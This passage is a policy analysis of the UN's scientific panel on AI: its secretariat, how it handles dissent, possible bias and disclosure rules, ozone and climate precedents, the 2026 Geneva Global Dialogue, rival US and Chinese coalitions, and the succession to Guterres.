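Governments wanted to protect the Panel from the UN as well. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for shrinking donations, lobby governments for larger mandates and interpret rules to suit themselves. Governments therefore wanted to limit the UN to administrative and logistical help. They were unwilling to give that work to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on all the UN agencies that work on AI.

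That office ended up coordinating the secretariat anyway, under Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy. Its staff also handle the Panel's fundraising and communications. The United Nations FAQ allows the secretariat to give "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", which is broader than the role Oweke describes.

The preliminary report lists nine rapporteurs from five UN bodies, including three from UNESCO and two from ITU. Three people from United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answer to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. The report does not explain what the rapporteurs did. They may only have taken notes, but someone who summarises a long discussion can influence the next draft. Britain asked in June how members and non-members had divided the drafting, but neither co-chair answered in detail.

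Since the UN doesn't review or approve the Panel's findings, its officials can't block a finished report, though they could still influence it earlier. There is little sign that they did. Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel dwelt on the weaknesses of existing rules instead of building on instruments like UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. If UNESCO's staff had steered the report, it would probably have been more favorable to UNESCO.

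Tucker and colleagues ask for a clear separation between the Panel's science and the digital office, which has its own policies to promote. Their case has become stronger since July, because Guterres is now campaigning for an international framework on AI risk and the Panel's secretariat reports to his envoy.

### How the members handle disagreement

When they met in Madrid, the members discussed what to do if one of them objected so strongly to a statement that the whole report was at risk. Bengio told the Assembly they decided that every member would have time to read the full, finished text and give it a "go" or "no-go". If someone refuses, the Panel publishes the report anyway and states the disagreement at the end. Nobody used this procedure for the preliminary report.

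Ressa said that in the earlier stages any member can challenge wording, add evidence or register that they cannot support a formulation, "and that dissent stays visible". It may be visible to the other members, but readers of the report see only a general disclaimer that the members' agreement is "broad, but not unilateral", presumably a slip for "unanimous".

Tucker and colleagues accuse the Panel of smoothing over disagreements it is supposed to document. They are partly right, because the Panel shows where studies conflict, as when it sets Danish employment data beside American data, but not where its members disagreed about what the studies mean. The members must have disagreed about something, since Ressa recalled "moments of hair-tearing frustration". If 30 members thought the evidence on a danger was strong and ten thought it was weak, a minister would learn more from those numbers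 than from a sentence all 40 could accept.

The final sign-off probably won't reveal such differences, because by then a member with doubts about two paragraphs has to choose between staying quiet and objecting in public to months of colleagues' work. Bengio also said that members sometimes settled for what a "sufficient majority" agreed on, but he didn't say how large that majority had to be.

Tucker and colleagues also want the Panel to publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations. This could make the members less independent, because some would stop arguing if managers at Meta or officials in Moscow could read who had argued for what. Confidential meetings protect members from their employers and governments. The Panel could keep the meetings closed and still publish members' disclosures, since keeping those confidential mainly protects privacy.

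### Signs of bias in the report

A reader can also look for outside influence in the report itself. Tucker and colleagues ask why the Panel gave the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk so much more prominence than the everyday harms of existing systems. They write that these priorities mirror the research of some of the Panel's best-known members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they think the Panel should explain how it ranked its topics.

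Bengio is presumably one of the people they mean, though most of the Panel's seven themes have little to do with catastrophe. The themes' relevance to policy explains why the report has a chapter on child safety, for example, but it doesn't explain how the members decided which findings to put first.

Ressa said that the Panel had "relied upon" the International AI Safety Report, Bengio's other project. This was sensible, because that report had already reviewed much of the same research. But if the two reports agree, governments should not count them as two independent opinions.

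Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel warns that companies often assess the safety of their own systems, but then relies on test scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them. This seems a little unfair to METR, which is separate from the developers. Such sources are also hard to avoid, since companies keep much of the best evidence to themselves. The Panel could at least say beside each figure who produced it and whether anyone else has checked it.

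Salvaggio suspects that industry influences the Panel through ideas. His evidence is the Panel's definition of AI, which he compares with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD described systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU restored "designed" in its AI Act of 2024, but the Panel left it out again and did not mention objectives. Salvaggio links this to Bengio's warnings about AI that acts in ways its designers did not expect. He argues that such warnings are free advertising for AI companies, because they make the companies' products sound enormously powerful and draw attention away from the people who build them.

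Much of the definition closely follows the OECD's 2023 text, so the Panel may simply have borrowed familiar language and shortened it. Salvaggio's theory also fits the September brief poorly. When the Panel released it, Bengio said that the agents' unintended goals raised serious questions about how companies train them. Salvaggio could reply that this again focuses on the machine, but people choose the training methods, and few companies would want publicity about their agents' unintended goals.

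### Which rules the public can read

After the February vote, Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. In June Britain asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology. It got no direct answer, though Bengio described the process aloud in useful detail. The table compares what is public with what apparently isn't.

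| Subject | Public | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|
| Members' interests | The duty to disclose them, and short biographies | The disclosures, who checks them, and when a member must step aside |
| Decisions | The co-chairs' spoken account of drafting and sign-off | Written rules of procedure, and how many members make a consensus |
| Money | The names of four donors | Amounts and conditions |
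| Outside help | The names and employers of secretariat staff | What the rapporteurs did, and rules for consulting other experts |

The last row will soon matter more, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans wider consultations before its next annual report. The EU has already asked how the Panel will avoid bias in choosing whom to consult.

Other scientific bodies publish more about their procedures. The British government has posted the principles and procedures for the advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, so Bengio has worked with public rules before. Under the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the scientific panel that helps enforce the EU's AI law must adopt rules of procedure, including voting rules, and review them at least every two years.

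Organizations differ more in how they handle experts' personal interests, according to Tucker and colleagues. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the AI Panel publish its members' declarations in full and have a committee that can tell members to withdraw from a discussion.

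The IPCC's arrangement would be the least the Panel could do, and it might suit members who have good reason to keep their affairs private. Full publication would be better for a body that assesses some of the world's richest companies and has some of their employees as members. It would also take little extra work, since members have already had to disclose their interests to the UN. Oweke thinks the decisions the Panel makes before its first annual report, due in May 2027, will determine whether it becomes an authority on AI.

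## Whether shared facts bring rival governments closer

Even if every government trusted the Panel, some might read its reports and carry on as before. Guterres told its members in March that shared facts would help decision-makers reach workable solutions. In the closest precedents, scientists warned governments about the ozone layer and the climate, and governments acted much more strictly on the ozone warning.

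### Ozone and climate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to stop using them altogether. Every UN member state has since joined the treaty.

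Peter Haas, an American political scientist, gave the best-known explanation in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). He credited an "epistemic community", his term for a network of experts who agree on what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what governments should do. In his account, atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials in the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UN Environment Programme persuaded the American government to push for controls, and other governments followed.

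This supports Guterres up to a point, but the AI Panel differs from Haas's experts, who shared a policy goal and some of whom had government jobs in which they could pursue it. The Panel's members have to keep their policy views out of the report, and most work at universities.

Later scholars doubted that the science had been so decisive. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), pointed out that the negotiators in Montreal officially disregarded the newly discovered ozone hole over Antarctica because scientists could not yet explain it. She thinks it influenced them anyway, by making delay look dangerous. Reiner Grundmann went further in *Ozone and Climate* (2006), arguing that governments adopted ambitious ozone rules while the science was still uncertain, and much weaker climate rules when most scientists agreed.

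Costs explain a lot of the difference. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared what American analysts had expected from each treaty. The Montreal Protocol was expected to cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would have far exceeded the costs even if no other country had joined. One estimate put the American costs of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, at $325 billion and the benefits at $12 billion. Such figures depend heavily on their assumptions, but a government that believed them had little reason to ratify Kyoto, and the United States never did.

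CFCs also had substitutes. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could hope to sell the replacements, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. Oil companies had nothing similar to sell in 1997. In 1990 richer countries set up a fund to help developing countries switch, and China and India joined the ozone treaty soon afterwards.

Climate science still had some effect on policy. In 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping global warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by around 2050, and many governments later adopted a target close to that date. But at a UN climate conference that December, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, all large oil producers, refused to "welcome" the report, although governments had approved its summary two months earlier.

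Oweke is more optimistic. He writes that climate change and biodiversity show how science can spur collective action when a panel balances scientific credibility with political legitimacy. That balance may be necessary, but it isn't enough, since governments fully met none of the 20 biodiversity targets they had set for 2020.

As with CFCs, a few producers of AI matter most, which helps. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the largest AI clusters. But no company yet sells an equally capable substitute that is reliably under control, and no government thought CFCs would decide which country dominated the century. If ozone is a guide, the two rivals are most likely to cooperate on measures that each would want even if the other did nothing.

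### What agreement among scientists proves

In June 2026 Maria Ressa told the General Assembly that the members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on the great majority of issues, according to the United Nations transcript. She said differences between nations had not been the hardest part of writing the preliminary report, and concluded that "if science can hold together across these divides, then governance can."

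Agreement among the panel's members doesn't mean their governments will move closer, because the members gave nothing up by agreeing. For example, a Chinese computer scientist can accept that AI agents are hard to control without agreeing to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre.

Ressa's account may even count against Guterres's argument. If experts from the United States, China and Russia agreed so readily, a lack of shared facts probably did not divide their governments, since their own scientists could have told them much the same thing. Agreement was also easier because the report was, in Ressa's phrase, "the floor of our concern". The members said less about how likely a catastrophe is or how soon it might come, which are the facts governments might really disagree about.

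The argument is stronger for countries with few AI researchers. Morocco's representative told the same meeting that governments had until then learned about AI from the companies that create it. The Moroccan government therefore learns more from the Panel than the US government does, but it has much less say over how the most advanced models are built.

### Findings without recommendations

The Panel leaves recommendations to governments, partly because its mandate requires it to and partly because Yoshua Bengio thinks making them would politicise the Panel. Switzerland's representative agreed in June that the Panel's role was not to draft political recommendations or take over the work of negotiators. Calling for licences for advanced models would have confirmed American suspicions of the UN, while calling on companies to share their technology would have pleased the Group of 77 and annoyed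 the companies' home governments. The members might well have failed to agree on either recommendation.

The objection is that facts alone change little. A minister in a small country who reads that safeguards are falling behind AI's capabilities still doesn't know whether to write a law, hire people to test models or wait. Brazil, Kenya and the Philippines told the co-chairs they hoped for recommendations. Britain accepted that the Panel could not prescribe policy, but asked how it would tell governments when its findings pointed to a clear need for action. Neither co-chair addressed this in their closing answers.

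In its finding about 2050, the IPCC told governments what a goal would require without telling them to adopt it. The AI Panel could do the same, for example by setting out what kind of testing would reliably detect a particular danger, or how much a rule had reduced accidents in a country that tried it.

At present, the UN panel often couldn't tell governments which AI rules work, because hardly anyone measures it. The governments that phased out CFCs had a technology panel, which included engineers from industry, to tell them which substitutes were ready. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives these assessments much of the credit for how quickly the treaty tightened. Governments dealing with AI have plenty of warnings but few tested remedies, which is probably a bigger problem than the lack of recommendations.

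Some readers attribute recommendations to the Panel that it did not make. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, said when closing the Global Dialogue in July that the Panel "asked us not to wait for certainty before acting". The Panel had described a dilemma in which both acting and waiting could be mistakes. Tammsaar's interpretation is understandable, though, because the co-chairs had talked so much about urgency.

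### What governments agreed in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Far more countries came than had taken part in the February vote on the Panel's members. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tammsaar gave higher figures in his closing speech, but he was counting registrations.

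The United States, which had skipped the Dialogue's launch, sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation "at the working level". It was a small step towards the UN process, or at least a sign that American officials preferred to make their case in person.

Strickland's speech shows how governments can share a fact and draw different conclusions. She said that companies know where AI is heading and that "Government is not" in the same position. The Panel had made a similar point about how much evidence companies keep to themselves. Strickland concluded that voluntary cooperation with industry was the only approach to AI security "agile enough" to work. Roberto Viola, who spoke for the European Union, also admitted to not knowing everything but concluded that governments needed independent evidence and multilateral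 talks. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* includes an automatic transcript of both speeches.

Viola also said the Panel's findings had already contributed to the Dialogue, and Ireland's minister called the Panel's role critical. Speeches like these seem to be the clearest use governments have made of the report so far. But governments can praise a report without acting on it, so a law or a budget based on the findings would be much better evidence that they matter.

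The co-chairs later published a summary, in which they saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them needs sustained investment.
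- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Few governments would object to the four areas, but they leave out the Panel's central warning about safeguards. The Dialogue had a session on safe and trustworthy AI, yet none of the areas covers loss of control, tests for advanced models or limits on what agents may do. They also leave open who would pay for the investment. Tammsaar said that governments lacked practical mechanisms rather than principles, and the four areas support his view.

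In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) finds that international texts on AI habitually set opportunities beside risks, as the wording here does. He also finds that states keep control of the decisions and mostly produce soft law, which is not legally binding. Such balanced wording is easy to sign because enthusiastic governments can stress the opportunities and worried ones the risks.

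In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested that countries reach "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning they would use the same terms, comparable risk categories and accident reports that other countries' officials could use. Chatham House thinks this is achievable even while geopolitical tension is rising, because the measures are technical. Bahrain told the meeting that it was leading early work on a study for a possible AI treaty. Costa Rica's plan fits Guterres's argument better, since regulators who define an accident differently can't learn much from each other's figures.

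The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the Dialogue's next session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Tammsaar wants governments to arrive with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments". This could be the last session. The UN describes the Dialogue as annual, but participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised in July pointed out that its current mandate covers only one more meeting. The Assembly could extend the mandate when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. If it doesn't, the Panel will keep writing reports, but the Dialogue will no longer meet to discuss them.

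### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China have each been gathering partners outside the UN. The table draws on the account by Tanner and colleagues.

| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Origin | Launched in December 2025 | Proposed by China's premier, Li Qiang, in 2025 |
| Signatories by July 2026 | 24 | 29 |
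| Main purpose | Secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths | Cooperation on AI, with help for countries to build their own capability |
| Doubts among experts | No public plan, and little money for its ambitions | No clear commitments, no Western members and few African ones |

Both groups attract members by offering something they want, as the ozone fund did, but members don't have to limit anything in return, and neither group exists mainly to control dangerous AI. One of Pax Silica's first projects is a pilot with Panama's ports and customs service to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. Many Pax Silica signatories also want to be sure they can keep using the best American models, after Washington held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. At the July discussion, some participants thought China had done more for other countries by releasing models that anyone can download than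 through its diplomacy.

Several of them feared that the two groups together would make people see AI governance as a choice between two camps. That seems a real danger, because a government that chooses its partners according to who will sell it chips has little reason to consult a report on safety first. The Panel has one advantage over both groups, since a country can use its findings without taking sides. Chatham House expects the UN's work to be most useful to countries outside the contest between the two powers.

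### American and Chinese statements on severe risk

American officials have shifted their position slightly since Kratsios dismissed existential risk at the Security Council in 2025. As of June 2026, a State Department official still opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

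China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke at the Global Dialogue about closing the gaps between countries, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). This is China's usual subject at the UN. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning about catastrophic harm, but the state news agency's English service writes for foreigners, so the quotation is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think.

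Chinese law provides better evidence. Participants in the July discussion noted that it uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the international safety reports, and that these categories now affect how people in China track AI problems. This is probably the strongest point in Guterres's favour, because an international group of scientists gave a rival government useful concepts for its own rules without anyone negotiating a treaty. But the reports came from Bengio's earlier project rather than the UN panel, and the participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw AI that matched people's general abilities.

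The participants also thought that international meetings were converging on the same list of risks, partly because of that project and the Panel's report. But they doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when a downloadable model causes an incident and how to report AI risks that could spread through the financial system. Both examples fit the lesson from ozone, since each government would want to know about a failing trading system whatever the other did.

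The United States and China may prefer to discuss AI privately. In Geneva, Romania's representative welcomed "the bilateral dialogue underway between leading AI powers", presumably meaning those two countries. Shared facts could help in private talks too, because an American negotiator could cite a Panel finding that Chinese scientists helped to write. Such a finding would be more persuasive in Beijing than an American intelligence report.

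The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggested in its September brief that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. If governments agreed, AI safety would be partly the responsibility of the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto.

### The search for a new Secretary-General

As of December 2026, the Security Council's 15 members had held ten secret straw polls without agreeing on a successor to Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The story lists AI among the subjects that divide the five permanent members, along with the wars in Iran and Ukraine.

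To succeed Guterres, a candidate needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto. In the latest poll, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade agency, had the support of 11 members, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight supporters, and only one permanent member opposed her. *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (Massoud, 2026) points out that the UN Charter doesn't specify what happens if the Council can't agree. Some diplomats have speculated that a senior UN official could act as caretaker.

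A new Secretary-General can't abolish the Panel or the Global Dialogue, because the General Assembly created both. Chatham House warns that the Dialogue could still become a lower priority, and so could the Panel. The next Secretary-General will choose the envoy who coordinates the Panel's secretariat and decide how hard to press governments and companies for money. If the Assembly keeps the Panel, the Secretary-General will presumably also propose its next members in 2029.

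The candidates' plans for AI are hard to judge. Grynspan's agency published a 2025 report on making AI more inclusive that proposed sharing computing power and technology, so she might put capacity-building first. Guterres's framework for managing AI's risks is more vulnerable because it depends heavily on his own campaigning. A caretaker would have little authority to press the United States and China to meet Guterres's deadline, and the second Global Dialogue opens only four months after he leaves.
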